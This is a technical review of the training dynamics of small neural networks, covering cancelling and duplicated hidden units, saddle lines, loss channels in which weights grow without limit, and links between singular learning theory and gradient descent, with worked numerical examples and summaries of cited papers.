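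Ordinary training is unlikely to reach these minima, because every hidden unit in them has the same input weights. Petzka and Sminchisescu call the example extremely degenerate and say that a properly initialised network has a vanishing chance of reaching it. They add that starting from a smaller network with several different units would make the duplication harder to notice.

They also proved a more favourable result for very wide networks. It requires squared error, a hidden layer with more units than there are training examples, no later layer wider than the one before it, and an activation function such as tanh or the sigmoid. Any setting of the weights then has points arbitrarily close to it from which a path leads to a perfect fit without the loss ever rising. Every local minimum with non-zero loss therefore belongs to a non-attracting region.

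Gradient descent will not necessarily follow such a path. Gradient flow stops at a stationary point, and along a stable stretch of the line no gradient pushes γ towards either end. Fukumizu and Amari suggested that training on one example at a time could help, because the noise would make the weights wander along the stretch until they reached a saddle and escaped, though this could take a long time.

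### Units with several outgoing weights

A split unit is less likely to form a minimum if it feeds several units in the next layer. Petzka and Sminchisescu showed that definite B is then no longer enough. For each unit s in the next layer, let D_s be the average product of three quantities: the derivative of the loss with respect to the input of unit s, the slope σ' of the split unit, and the vector of inputs to the split unit. If v_s is the weight from the split unit to unit s, the derivative for the split unit's input weights is

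Σ v_s D_s.

Stationarity makes this sum zero, but the splitting line has a stretch of minima only if every D_s is zero. With one output and one hidden layer, the sum has a single term, so the condition holds if the outgoing weight is nonzero. With several outgoing weights, the terms can cancel without being zero individually.

The condition comes from combining two changes. The copies can exchange some of their outgoing weight to unit s, which by itself leaves the loss exactly constant, and they can separate their input weights. If D_s is not zero, combining these adds a term to the loss proportional to the product of the two changes, and reversing either change reverses the term's sign. The Hessian then has a negative eigenvalue, whatever B is.

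Petzka and Sminchisescu therefore expect splitting to produce saddles more often than minima in deeper networks. They could still construct exceptions from a network with one unit in each hidden layer, where each sum again has only one term.

### How often does training stop on these lines?

Martinelli and colleagues measured this in small networks with a two-dimensional input and one output. The target was the logarithm of a modified Rosenbrock function, a standard optimisation test function with a curved valley. Its complicated shape and lack of symmetry make many different solutions possible. They trained the networks on a regular grid of 10,000 inputs. The activation function was sigmoid(4z) + softplus(z), which has none of the sign symmetries described earlier.

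They trained networks with one to five units, using from 100 random starting points for the smallest network up to 1,600 for the largest. A numerical solver followed gradient flow on the full training set, so only the starting weights varied between runs. This setup excludes the noise that might help a network escape.

In networks without biases, between 10% and 30% of runs ended on a stable stretch of a saddle line, depending on network size. Martinelli and colleagues identified these runs by looking for units with equal input weights. The final losses supported this, since networks of different sizes often reached exactly the same loss, as they would if the larger network computed the same function as the smaller one.

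They also tested one splitting line. They took a trained two-unit network, split the unit with the negative output weight at different values of γ, and moved the weights by 10⁻⁷ along the eigenvector for the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue. For γ between 0 and 1, gradient flow stayed on the stable stretch of the line. Outside that interval, it left the line and reached other minima. The theorem predicts this pattern for positive definite B.

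Adding biases removed nearly all the stable stretches. Networks of different sizes then rarely reached the same loss, and few or none had duplicate units. With or without biases, many of the other runs followed valleys in which the weights kept growing.

The size of B explains part of the difference. In this task, B is a 2 × 2 matrix without biases and a 3 × 3 matrix with them. At a given setting of the weights, the larger matrix contains the smaller one, and adding a row and column to a symmetric matrix never raises its smallest eigenvalue or lowers its largest. Adding biases can therefore make a definite B indefinite, but cannot make an indefinite B definite. With one input and no biases, B is a single number, so unless it is zero, every splitting line that starts at a suitable minimum has a stable stretch. Fukumizu and Amari simulated this case with two logistic units.

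This comparison is incomplete because networks with biases also converge to different weights, and Martinelli and colleagues say it is hard to determine in general whether B is definite. They measured these frequencies with one target and one activation function, although they also found few or no exact duplicates in a larger set of experiments with biases.

The 10–30% figure counts duplicates whose output weights have the same sign as well as duplicates whose signs are opposite. Only those with opposite signs partly cancel, so the figure is also not a rate of cancellation. The one line that Martinelli and colleagues examined in detail was stable only where the signs agreed.

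## Why do some cancelling pairs grow without limit?

Many of the runs that did not stop on a splitting line followed a channel to infinity, in which two units' input weights converge while their output weights grow with opposite signs. Such a pair approximates a derivative of the activation function, and in general the approximation becomes exact only as the output weights go to infinity.

### A unit plus a gated linear unit

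As before, x includes a constant coordinate for the bias. Martinelli and colleagues rewrite the two units as

w₁ = w + εΔ and w₂ = w − εΔ,

q₁ = Q/2 + a/(2ε) and q₂ = Q/2 − a/(2ε).

Here w is the mean of the two input weight vectors, 2ε is the distance between them, and Δ is a vector of length 1 pointing from the second to the first. Q is the sum of the output weights, and a is their difference multiplied by ε. Together the units compute

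(Q/2)[σ(w₁·x) + σ(w₂·x)] + (a/(2ε))[σ(w₁·x) − σ(w₂·x)].

Now let ε shrink while w, Δ, Q and a stay fixed. The first part tends to Qσ(w·x). The second part is a difference divided by a distance, so it tends to a derivative, and the limit is

Qσ(w·x) + a(Δ·x)σ'(w·x).

The first term is an ordinary unit. The second is a gated linear unit, which multiplies the linear function Δ·x by the gate σ'(w·x). For softplus, the gate is the sigmoid, so this second term is close to a(Δ·x) on one side of the line w·x = 0 and close to zero on the other.

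If Q = 0 and a = 1, the output weights are ±5 at ε = 0.1 and ±50 at ε = 0.01. The table shows such a pair for softplus units with one input, no bias and a mean input weight of 1. At x = 2, the limit is 1.7616.

| ε | Output weights | First unit at x = 2 | Second unit at x = 2 | Sum | Distance from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±5 | 11.525 | −9.765 | 1.7605 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | ±50 | 107.228 | −105.467 | 1.7616 | 0.00001 |
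| 0.001 | ±500 | 1,064.345 | −1,062.583 | 1.7616 | 0.0000001 |

In the last row, two contributions of more than 1,000 leave a remainder of less than 2. With several inputs, this remainder is more flexible than an ordinary softplus unit, whose input weights determine both where it turns on and the direction in which its output rises. In a gated linear unit, w determines where the gate opens and Δ determines the direction of the slope, which can differ from the direction of w.

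The distance from the limit falls by a factor of 100 whenever ε falls by a factor of 10. The units lie on opposite sides of w, so their first-order errors cancel, and the remaining error is approximately

ε²[(Q/2)(Δ·x)²σ''(w·x) + (a/6)(Δ·x)³σ'''(w·x)].

Larger groups can produce higher derivatives. Three units with input weights w + εΔ, w and w − εΔ approximate a second derivative if their output weights are in the ratio 1:−2:1. These output weights must grow like 1/ε² as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.1, for example, they are 100, −200 and 100.

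### Why a channel looks like a flat minimum

Let L₀ be the loss in the limit, r₀ the residual there, and f₂ the expression in square brackets above. For squared error, the loss near the end of the channel is approximately

L₀ + κε², with κ = E[r₀f₂].

If κ is positive, the loss keeps falling as the units approach each other. If κ is negative, the loss is lower at a small positive separation than in the limit, so minimizing the loss does not require the pair to grow without limit.

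The difference between the output weights is D = q₁ − q₂ = a/ε. The remaining gap in the loss is κa²/D², and its slope with respect to D has size 2κε³/|a|. Doubling D therefore divides the gap by four and the slope by eight.

Under gradient flow, the speed along the channel is proportional to this slope, so D grows like the fourth root of time. Reaching output weights ten times larger therefore takes about 10,000 times as long. This fits Martinelli and colleagues' experiments. Their solvers never stopped inside a channel, but with reasonable computing budgets they never reached 1/ε above a few hundred, even in small networks.

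The channel also becomes narrower as it becomes flatter. If the output weights stay fixed and the input weights move by equal amounts in opposite directions, the output changes in proportion to a/ε. In the softplus example at ε = 0.01, changing the input weights from 1.01 and 0.99 to 1.02 and 0.98 doubles the pair's output at x = 1, from 0.73 to 1.46. The curvature of the loss in this direction grows like 1/ε².

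This narrowing limits how far gradient descent with step size η can follow the channel. Steps overshoot and grow in any direction where the curvature exceeds 2/η, so descent becomes unstable once ε falls to a value roughly proportional to √η. By then, the output weights can reach a size proportional to 1/√η, and the remaining gap in the loss is proportional to η. A step size 100 times smaller would allow output weights ten times larger, but training would need far more steps to reach them.

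Ordinary checks do not reveal this. If κ and a are both 1, then at ε = 0.01 the loss is within 0.0001 of its limit, the slope along the channel is 0.000002, and the curvature along it is 0.00000006. The output weights are only about 50. A flat minimum could give much the same numbers. The largest Hessian eigenvalue is more informative. In one set of networks, Martinelli and colleagues found that it was higher in channels than at finite minima and kept rising during training. Such a solution can therefore count as flat or sharp, depending on which eigenvalue one measures.

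### Does the loss fall all the way?

The limit of the pair's output and the ε² expansion follow from calculus, but they do not prove that a particular run will continue to infinity, because κ could be negative or the other weights could be unstable near the limit. Martinelli and colleagues have no general proof, so they tested this numerically.

One test used a network with eight inputs and eight softplus units, two of which had entered a channel. The researchers halved ε while keeping w, Δ, Q and a fixed, recomputed the four sets of weights, and resumed gradient flow so the network could settle back to the bottom of the channel. They repeated this many times, and the loss fell each time. The gap between the loss and its limit shrank in proportion to ε², and Q and a approached constant values. This is strong evidence for that network over the range of ε tested.

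Another test showed that not every valley beside a splitting line is a channel. The researchers split one unit of a trained three-unit network at γ = 1.5, which gives the two copies output weights of opposite sign, and then moved the weights slightly off the line in each of two opposite directions. A two-dimensional slice of the loss showed similar valleys on both sides. Gradient flow entered a channel on one side but reached an ordinary finite minimum on the other, because weights outside the slice also changed. The channel became parallel to the splitting line but was not close to it.

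### A network whose best solution is at infinity

The clearest case has only four parameters. The target is

erf((5x + 2.5)/√2) + erf((5x − 2.5)/√2),

where erf, the error function, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The target climbs from −2 to 2 in two steps, at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5, and is nearly flat in between. The network has two units with activation erf(z/√2) and no biases, and the inputs follow a standard normal distribution. Without a bias, each unit is steepest at x = 0, where the target is nearly flat. One unit alone can therefore do no better than a mean squared error of about 0.047.

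At the end of a channel, the pair computes

Q erf(wx/√2) + a x √(2/π) e^(−w²x²/2).

If a is negative, the second term offsets the slope of the first near x = 0 and fades away further out. With w = 3, which is close to the best value, the best choices are Q ≈ 2.04 and a ≈ −5.90. The slopes at x = 0 are then about 4.9 and −4.7, and the mean squared error is about 0.0015. At ε = 0.1, the pair that approximates this function is

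−28.5 erf(3.1x/√2) + 30.5 erf(2.9x/√2).

Martinelli and colleagues found three kinds of stable solution for this network. One is a stretch of duplicate units, which fits no better than a single unit. The other two are channels, one with a much lower loss than the other. They calculated that κ is positive at the end of both channels, so the loss falls all the way along each. The best solution lies at the end of the lower-loss channel, which no finite weights can reach. The loss falls so slowly along this channel that even a small weight penalty would move the optimum away from the end.

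They also trained this network with stochastic gradient descent and with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, using batches of 16 from a fixed set of 4,096 inputs. Both methods reached the entrances to the channels easily but had moved only a little way along them after about 50,000 passes through the data. Stopping early still reduces accuracy only slightly, because a pair with a moderate ε already computes nearly the same function as the limit.

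### How often does training enter a channel?

For a broader count, Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 networks from standard random starting points. Most had 2, 4, 8 or 16 inputs and one hidden layer of 2, 4, 8 or 16 units. These networks used softplus and erf units with biases. A smaller group had two or three hidden layers of four softplus units each. Each configuration had 50 random starts, and a solver followed gradient flow on the full training set.

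One of the five kinds of target was a version of the Rosenbrock function from their earlier experiment, extended to more inputs. The other four were random functions drawn from Gaussian processes with a scale parameter of 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 10. Higher values gave bumpier functions.

Martinelli and colleagues classified a run as a channel if its parameter norm exceeded 1,000 and at least two units had input weight vectors with a cosine distance below 0.01, an angle of less than about 8 degrees. To check the classification, they measured how much of each late weight update ran parallel to a splitting line. Most updates ran parallel to one, but some runs failed the check, and the researchers suspect that these runs were misclassified because of the thresholds. Part of the mismatch came from networks with several channel pairs or with groups of three or more units, and it shrank when they included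 these groups. The thresholds could also exclude runs that had entered a channel but not yet reached the required norm.

Training had a substantial probability of ending in a channel for all five kinds of target, and a higher one for the bumpier random functions. Martinelli and colleagues had expected this difference, because a derivative of the activation function can help fit abrupt changes. The final losses in channels had a similar distribution to those at finite minima, so a run that enters a channel has not necessarily failed. In networks with three hidden layers, channels appeared in every layer and sometimes in several layers at once.

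These results show that channels are common in small networks trained to unusual precision on smooth regression problems, but not how common they are in large models. Martinelli and colleagues expect channels in the fully connected layers of transformers and in convolutional networks, but said at publication that they were still measuring how often channels occur there.

### Pairs of ReLU units

Martinelli and colleagues do not settle to what extent channels arise with ReLU. The derivative of a ReLU is a step from 0 to 1, so the gated linear unit in the limit would usually jump along the line w·x = 0. A pair at a positive separation replaces the jump with a steep ramp.

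For a continuous target, the ramp gives a lower loss than the jump. Suppose the residual changes from r₋ to r₊ across the jump. Within the strip that the ramp covers, the average squared residual is (r₋² + r₊²)/2 with a jump in the middle and (r₋² + r₋r₊ + r₊²)/3 with the ramp, which is lower by (r₊ − r₋)²/6. The strip's width is proportional to ε, so if the inputs have a smooth distribution, the loss falls in proportion to ε as the units move apart from the limit. A ReLU pair of this kind should therefore settle at a finite separation if the target and the rest of the network are continuous.

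With a finite training set, however, making the ramp steeper has no effect on the loss once the ramp fits between two neighbouring inputs, so the loss does not drive the pair to grow or shrink any further.

Later work from the same group studies other ways ReLU training fails. In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) divided unsuccessful runs into those where at least one unit's fold had moved outside the range of the data and those where every fold stayed inside. They did not classify channels separately, so their success rates do not show how common ReLU channels are.

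### Targets with no best approximation

Girosi and Poggio proved in 1990, long before the work on channels, that a sigmoid network of fixed size may have no best approximation to a target. They showed that the functions these networks compute do not form a closed set, so a sequence of them can converge to a function outside the set. If that function is the target, the error can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it.

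A step function gives a simple example. The two-unit network

ReLU(nx + 1) − ReLU(nx)

is 0 to the left of −1/n and 1 to the right of 0. Since it equals n ReLU(x + 1/n) − n ReLU(x), it can also be written as a pair with output weights n and −n and biases 1/n apart. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, its mean squared distance from a step at zero is 1/(6n), which tends to zero. But every ReLU network is continuous, so none of any size equals the step. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) includes a general result of this kind for two units with one input.

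The largest error in this example stays at 1 however large n is, because the ramp reaches 1 just before the step does. Whether a best approximation exists can therefore depend on how the error is measured. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018) proved in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* that, for common activation functions, the set of functions that a fixed-size network can represent is not closed when the error is an average, such as the mean squared error. When the error is the largest difference over all inputs, the set is still not closed for most activation functions, but it is closed for ReLU. The textbook gives the ReLU result for networks with one hidden layer.

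These examples allow every input in an interval. *Best k-layer neural network approximations* (Lim, Michałek and Qi, 2019) showed that the problem can also occur with a finite data set. It gives six labelled data points that a ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs can fit as closely as one likes but never exactly. The argument about ramps and jumps therefore does not guarantee that every ReLU training problem has a minimum.

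According to *Nonclosedness of Sets of Neural Networks in Sobolev Spaces* (2020), the functions that a fixed-size network can represent form a closed set if all its parameters stay within a fixed bound. So if a sequence of fixed-size networks converges to a function that no network of that size can represent, their parameters must grow without limit.

### When gradient flow must diverge

Even when the loss has no minimum, training may stop at a worse solution instead of heading towards infinity. *SAD Neural Networks* (Kranz, Gallon and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient flow has only two possible outcomes for networks of any depth with common smooth activation functions, including tanh, softplus and GELU. Either the weights converge to a stationary point, or their norm tends to infinity while the loss approaches an "asymptotic critical value". This is a loss level that the network can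 approach with ever larger weights while the product of the weight norm and the gradient norm tends to zero. A channel fits this description because its weights grow like 1/ε and its gradient shrinks like ε³, so their product shrinks like ε².

They then considered polynomial targets of degree two or more. If the network and the data set are large enough, the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it. These networks grow at most linearly far from the origin, so they cannot equal a polynomial such as x² everywhere. For the activation functions in the theorem, a large enough finite data set already rules out an exact fit. Kranz and colleagues also proved that under gradient flow, the loss approaches its lowest possible value if it starts close enough to it. With a polynomial target, no finite parameters attain that value, so the parameters must grow without limit.

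The theorem does not cover stochastic gradient descent. Kranz and colleagues ran experiments with stochastic gradient descent and other optimisers, and saw the norm of the weights grow as the loss fell. One of the experiments used images of handwritten digits. They describe these experiments as a proof of concept. The result for polynomials does not hold for ReLU networks, for which global minima exist.

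Not every run that diverges contains a cancelling pair of the kind Martinelli and colleagues describe. For example, two softplus units can approximate x² as

(4/δ²)[softplus(δx) + softplus(−δx) − 2 ln 2],

and the approximation improves as δ shrinks. At δ = 0.1, both output weights are 400 and the output bias is about −554.5, while the output at x = 1 is 0.9996. The two output weights have the same sign, so the units do not cancel each other, and the large constant that they produce cancels against the output bias instead. Growing weights alone are therefore not enough to identify a channel.

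## What do cancelling units do to gradient descent?

Whether two units with the same input weights stay identical during training depends on their output weights. If their output weights are also equal, the units have equal gradients, so they remain identical under gradient flow. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends this to ReLU units with proportional weights, which stay proportional, and to units whose weights are all zero, which stay at zero. Each such relation makes the network behave as if it had one fewer unit.

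A zero-type pair, with output weights q and −q, usually comes apart. As before, let the input weights w include the bias, and let h(w) be the average product of the residual and σ(w·x). At the moment when the pair cancels,

d(w₁ − w₂)/dt = −2q ∇h(w)

d(q₁ + q₂)/dt = −2h(w).

The pair adds 2h(w)² + 2q²‖∇h(w)‖² to the rate at which the loss falls. In the earlier example with σ(z) = z + z² + z³, a pair at w = 2 has h = 2 and a slope of 5. If the output weights are 1 and −1, the pair lowers the loss at an initial rate of 58 per unit of time. If they are 0.1 and −0.1, the rate is 8.5. A pair with large opposite output weights therefore breaks up faster than one with small ones.

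Gradient descent doesn't change a cancelling pair when the network fits the training data perfectly. It also doesn't change a pair whose incoming weights are copied from another unit in a network at a stationary point, but a small disturbance then usually makes the two units move apart.

Random starting weights almost never make two units exactly identical, so for duplicates the practical question is what happens to a small difference. Suppose two copies share an output weight a equally at a stationary point, and their input weights differ by a small vector u. The earlier formula for splitting a unit gives

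du/dt = −½Bu.

If B is positive definite, the copies converge and training stays on the plateau. If B has a negative eigenvalue −β, the difference grows like e^(βt/2) in that direction. Making the initial difference ten times smaller adds about 4.6/β to the time training takes to leave the plateau, so two units can delay training for a long time without ever being exactly equal.

### Starting with cancelling pairs

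Researchers sometimes deliberately initialize a network with zero-type pairs. They draw half of the units at random, copy each one's input weights and bias, and give the copy the original's output weight with the sign flipped. If the output bias is zero, the network initially outputs exactly zero on every input, so its first residual is minus the target.

This start does not slow training. After a short time t, a pair contributes approximately

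−2t[h(w)σ(w·x) + q²(∇h(w)·x)σ'(w·x)],

which is twice the change that one of its units would have produced alone. The opposite output weights cancel the units' initial outputs but not their first changes. Setting all the output weights to zero would also make the starting output zero, but then the input weights would have no gradient at first. With a ReLU or tanh network, setting every weight and bias to zero would leave only the output bias able to move.

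### Plateaus before the units specialise

In *Exact Solution for On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla (1995) studied a network trained by gradient descent to match a target network, using each example only once. They derived equations for the overlaps between the two networks' weights that become exact as the number of inputs grows. The solutions can include a long plateau where every unit resembles all the target units about equally. The loss falls again when the units specialise, each moving towards a different target unit.

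A case with two units is small enough to calculate. Let the target be

erf(a·x/√2) + erf(b·x/√2),

where a and b are perpendicular vectors of length 1 and the inputs are standard normal. The network has the same form, with its output weights fixed at 1. If its units are identical, their best common input weight vector is (a + b)/√6. The loss there is about 0.0116, compared with 1/3 for a network that outputs zero.

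This point is a saddle. The units' common weight along a + b approaches its resting value at a rate of about 0.59, while a difference between the units along a − b grows at a rate of about 0.066. Leaving the plateau is therefore about nine times slower than reaching it, and it takes longer still if the difference is small when the units arrive. Each tenfold reduction in that difference adds about 35 units of time. Both output weights are positive, so the units do not cancel.

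In *Dynamics of Learning Near Singularities in Layered Networks*, Wei, Amari and colleagues (2008) analysed the paths of gradient descent around the set of weights where two units coincide. They distinguished plateaus on this set from plateaus near it. The kind that occurs depends on whether the set is stable and on where training begins.

Noise does not always help a network leave a plateau sooner. Fukumizu and Amari suggested that online learning, which trains on one example at a time, could help a network drift off a stable plateau. But *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (Maleknia and Sato, 2026) cites an earlier study of the same kind of two-unit network in which online learning strengthened the plateaus for some amounts of variation in the sampled data, because the shared noise synchronized the two units.

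### From a plateau to an overfitted solution

Maleknia and Sato follow training beyond the plateau, to the point where the network starts to fit noise in the labels. Their network has two tanh units, one input and no biases, and the target is 2 tanh(x), which a single unit could compute. They draw 100 inputs from a standard normal distribution, label them once without noise and once with noise of standard deviation 0.2, and run gradient descent for two million steps.

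In both cases the weights first approached a region where the network acts like a smaller one, which produced a plateau. They then moved slowly through settings where the network's output was close to the target function. With noisy labels they eventually left these settings for an overfitted solution with lower training error but higher error on the true function. The early paths were almost the same with and without noise, so the network fitted the noise only late in training.

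Maleknia and Sato call this a saddle-saddle-attractor scenario. The second saddle exists because of the noise. At weights that compute the target exactly, the residual on each training example is minus that example's noise, so the gradient of the training loss is almost surely not zero. Training still slows down near these weights. In the two-unit example, they include a line of duplicates with w₁ = w₂ = 1 and output weights that add up to 2. This line also includes output weights that partly cancel, such as 3 and −1.

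Maleknia and Sato also proved that, with high probability, the global minimum of the training loss is unique apart from reordering units and flipping their signs. The theorem assumes bounded weights and at least as many examples as parameters. Its probability bound approaches 1 as the noise shrinks. They say that more data have the same effect, but this holds only if another quantity in the bound grows fast enough to offset the typical length of the noise vector, which grows like the square root of the number of examples.

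Training may not reach the global minimum even if it is unique. Maleknia and Sato say that training fails only from starting points with exactly identical units, which form a set of zero volume. Fukumizu and Amari's theorem suggests otherwise, because it predicts stable stretches for networks like this one, and these attract all starting points in some region around them. All of Maleknia and Sato's runs converged to the same solution, so these regions may be small or far from where the runs started.

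### What the theory of small starting weights adds

Zhang and colleagues explain how training can pass through a series of such saddles. A stationary point of a small network reappears in any wider one, for instance when the surplus units are dead. These points are connected by sets of weights on which the wide network acts like a narrow one, and gradient flow that is exactly on such a set stays on it. If training escapes a saddle close to the set with one more effective unit, it is likely to stop next at a saddle that uses that unit. The loss then falls in steps, and a ReLU network gains bends as it trains.

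Zhang and colleagues found that the surplus units at the saddles in these paths are near zero, have weights proportional to those of other units, or, in linear networks, have weights that are combinations of the others', whereas Fukumizu and Amari's saddles have plain duplicates. Saad and Solla's plateau differs because they kept the output weights fixed. When the input weights of such a network are close to zero, every unit with the same output weight receives nearly the same gradient, so the units become alike. If the output weights are also small and trainable, a unit's growth depends on its own size and direction, so some units can stay near zero while others grow.

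For linear networks, Zhang and colleagues calculated how sharply the stages separate. Each pattern in the data grows exponentially, at a rate equal to its singular value, which measures how strongly the inputs and outputs vary together along that pattern. Suppose all the weights start at about 0.0001 and the second pattern has half the singular value of the first. When the first reaches a size of about 1, the second has reached only about 0.01. In networks with quadratic units, the units separate instead of the patterns, because units that start slightly larger grow much faster.

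*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) turns the same idea into a procedure that predicts the order, timing and size of the drops in the loss. It divides the units into dormant ones, with very small weights, and active ones. A dormant unit's utility, −q h(w) in this report's notation, is how strongly its output correlates with the part of the target that the network has not yet fit. Each dormant unit first turns towards a direction of higher utility and then grows. When one becomes large enough to affect the output, the active units readjust together until the loss stops falling, and the cycle repeats.

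If the utility U, measured for weights scaled to length 1, stays constant, a ReLU unit without a bias takes time of about log(1/s)/(2U) to grow from size s to size 1. A unit with a squared activation takes (1/s − 1)/(3U). Reducing s from 0.01 to 0.001 therefore makes growth take 1.5 times as long for the ReLU unit and about ten times as long for the squared unit.

The two units in a small zero-type pair have utilities of equal size and opposite sign, so one grows while the other shrinks until its input weights have turned to a more useful direction. Such a pair cannot last through the dormant stage unless both utilities are zero. In weight cancellation, by contrast, the units have input weights that point in different directions, and they can both have positive utility.

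Most of this theory still lacks a general proof. Kunin and colleagues proved that their procedure matches gradient flow as the starting weights approach zero, but only for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own pair of weights. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) extends the saddle-to-saddle analysis to deep versions of these networks. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2026), Bantzis, Simon and Jacot analysed the first escape, from the saddle at zero. They found that in the best escape direction, one pattern dominates the weights more strongly in deeper layers. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes a proof covering all of training, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem.

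### Do Bayesian phases predict training?

Carroll's posterior experiments belong to singular learning theory, the Bayesian theory behind the learning coefficient λ. Carroll points out that this theory does not include training time. Its transitions occur as the number of examples or the target changes, whereas a training run usually keeps both fixed.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared the two kinds of transition directly. Their network compresses six inputs into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct all six:

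f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Only one input is nonzero at a time, with a value between 0 and 1. Each column of W is a point in the plane that represents one input. At many of the stationary points, the nonzero columns form a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five inputs and ignores the sixth, while a hexagon represents all six. A plus sign in a polygon's name means the network outputs a small constant guess for one ignored input.

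To compare Bayesian sampling with training, Chen and colleagues first sampled the posterior with a standard normal prior, using ten data sets at each sample size. They then ran stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 examples in batches of 20, starting close to a square to make transitions from high-loss points easier to observe. A second set of 400 runs started from samples of the posterior for 100 examples. During training, the loss plateaued at the levels of the known polygons, and the estimated learning coefficient rose when the loss dropped.

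| Transition | Loss | Learning coefficient | Examples at which the formula predicts it | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square with one plus → pentagon | 0.1042 → 0.0687 | About 5 → 7 | About 380 | Yes |
| Pentagon → pentagon with one plus | 0.0687 → 0.0618 | 7 → 8.5 | About 1,600 | Yes |
| Pentagon → hexagon | 0.0687 → 0.0482 | 7 → 8.5 | About 600 | No |

The predictions come from setting the free energies of two phases equal, including a term for the prior. The figure of 1,600 is a separate calculation from Chen and colleagues' values. In the posterior samples, the hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples, close to the prediction. However, the formula uses the full squared error, while the likelihood in the paper uses half of it. Using half in the formula would raise the prediction to about 1,300, so the close agreement depends on which version the sampler used.

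Chen and colleagues proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which is that every transition in training has a matching Bayesian transition between the same two phases. They observed eight different transitions in training. Free-energy calculations supported a match for six of them and were inconclusive for the other two, whose Bayesian counterparts would occur at small sample sizes where the formula is unreliable. Under the hypothesis, a Bayesian transition need not have a match in training, so the failure to observe a move from pentagon to hexagon in training does not refute it. They suggest that this move may occur in training with low probability.

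A match between two phases is also weaker than it sounds. By the same free-energy values, the pentagon with one plus never has the largest share of the posterior, because the plain pentagon has a larger share up to about 1,600 examples and the hexagon has a larger share from about 200 onwards. Training still moves to the pentagon with one plus, although with 1,000 examples the posterior would favour the hexagon.

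The experiment tests whether the same stationary points matter for both processes, and in this network they do. It does not test cancellation between hidden units. The columns of a regular polygon sum to zero, but the inputs arrive one at a time, so their contributions are never added together.

### Can free energy predict how long a transition takes?

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested the stronger claim that the time a transition takes depends exponentially on the change in free energy. The idea comes from the Arrhenius law for the speed of chemical reactions.

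The first test used 500 small networks trained on 40% of the possible pairs for addition modulo 53. Only 168 grokked, going from memorising to generalising. Among these, the logarithm of the waiting time fell as the measured change in free energy rose, but the fit was weak. Lakkapragada counts this as consistent with the hypothesis. But the formula as written predicts the opposite trend if its temperature is positive, as temperatures normally are. Excluding the 332 networks that did not grok may also have biased the result, since some might have grokked with more training.

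In the second test, with 60 toy models of superposition, the line rose instead of falling. Its direction depended on the method used to detect transitions, and Lakkapragada called the result inconclusive.

Neither test measured the height of the barrier between two states, the most important quantity in the chemical law. The speed of a reaction depends on this height, not on the difference between the states themselves. Lakkapragada leaves a method for estimating such barriers to future work. Until someone has such a method, these results provide little evidence for or against a connection between free energy and training time.

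### Why training might ignore the posterior

A posterior sampler visits regions in proportion to their probability, but gradient descent follows one path from one starting point. Under gradient flow the loss never rises, so a network that has entered the region around one minimum cannot cross a barrier to another. Without surplus units, orientation reversal produces minima separated in this way. If the labels contain no noise, even stochastic gradient descent stops at a perfect fit, because the residual is zero on every example and so the gradient is zero on every batch. The network then stays in the first such arrangement it reaches, even if that arrangement has little posterior probability.

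Gradient flow, unlike a posterior sampler, also keeps q² − ‖w‖² constant for each ReLU unit, where q is the output weight and w contains the input weights and bias. If this difference starts at zero or above, q can never change sign, because passing through zero with nonzero w would make the difference negative. If this holds for every unit, the numbers of positive and negative units are fixed from the start. This fits Tinaz and colleagues' finding that two units failed to learn a line only when their output weights began with the same sign.

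The path also depends on the starting weights and the optimiser, neither of which appears in the posterior. Zhang and colleagues note that the same architectures can train in stages or smoothly, depending on the starting weights. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) discusses spectral gradient descent, an idealised form of the optimiser Muon, in deep linear networks. Ordinary gradient descent learns the patterns in the data one at a time and slows down near a saddle before each, whereas the spectral version learns them all at the same speed and does not pass through these saddles.

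Some evidence connects training with the posterior. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes a 2018 study in which an estimated posterior over functions correlated well with how often stochastic gradient descent found each function. But two reversed arrangements compute the same function, so a correlation between functions cannot show which arrangement training reaches more often.

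Daniel Murfet, one of Chen's co-authors, accepts much of the objection. In a 2024 interview, Filan's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, he said that nobody has rigorously justified the step from the posterior to stochastic gradient descent. He expects the connection to be hardest to make for solutions that lie far apart, because which one training reaches depends on its whole path. He finds it more plausible when training could take either of two similar next steps, one of which lowers the loss more but adds more complexity.

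Murfet responds by testing the theory's predictions. He also argues that the learning coefficient is useful even without the connection, since it describes how small changes in the weights affect the loss. When Filan asked about the effect of starting weights, Murfet speculated that the prior's contribution to the free energy might explain it, but said he had not studied this.

Weight cancellation is the harder case because the two arrangements lie far apart. Carroll sampled the posterior and Chen and colleagues studied a different kind of network, so neither measured how often gradient descent ends in the cancelling arrangement.

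The early part of training can at least be calculated for a symmetric target. One example is Carroll's square target, with inputs spread evenly over a square and all units starting very small. The output bias soon removes the average error, and symmetry makes the residual uncorrelated with both inputs. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, a unit and its reversed copy therefore have the same utility, h(w) = h(−w), so they grow at the same rate and follow mirror-image paths. If the starting weights are equally likely to point either way, gradient descent at first keeps both orientations equally likely.

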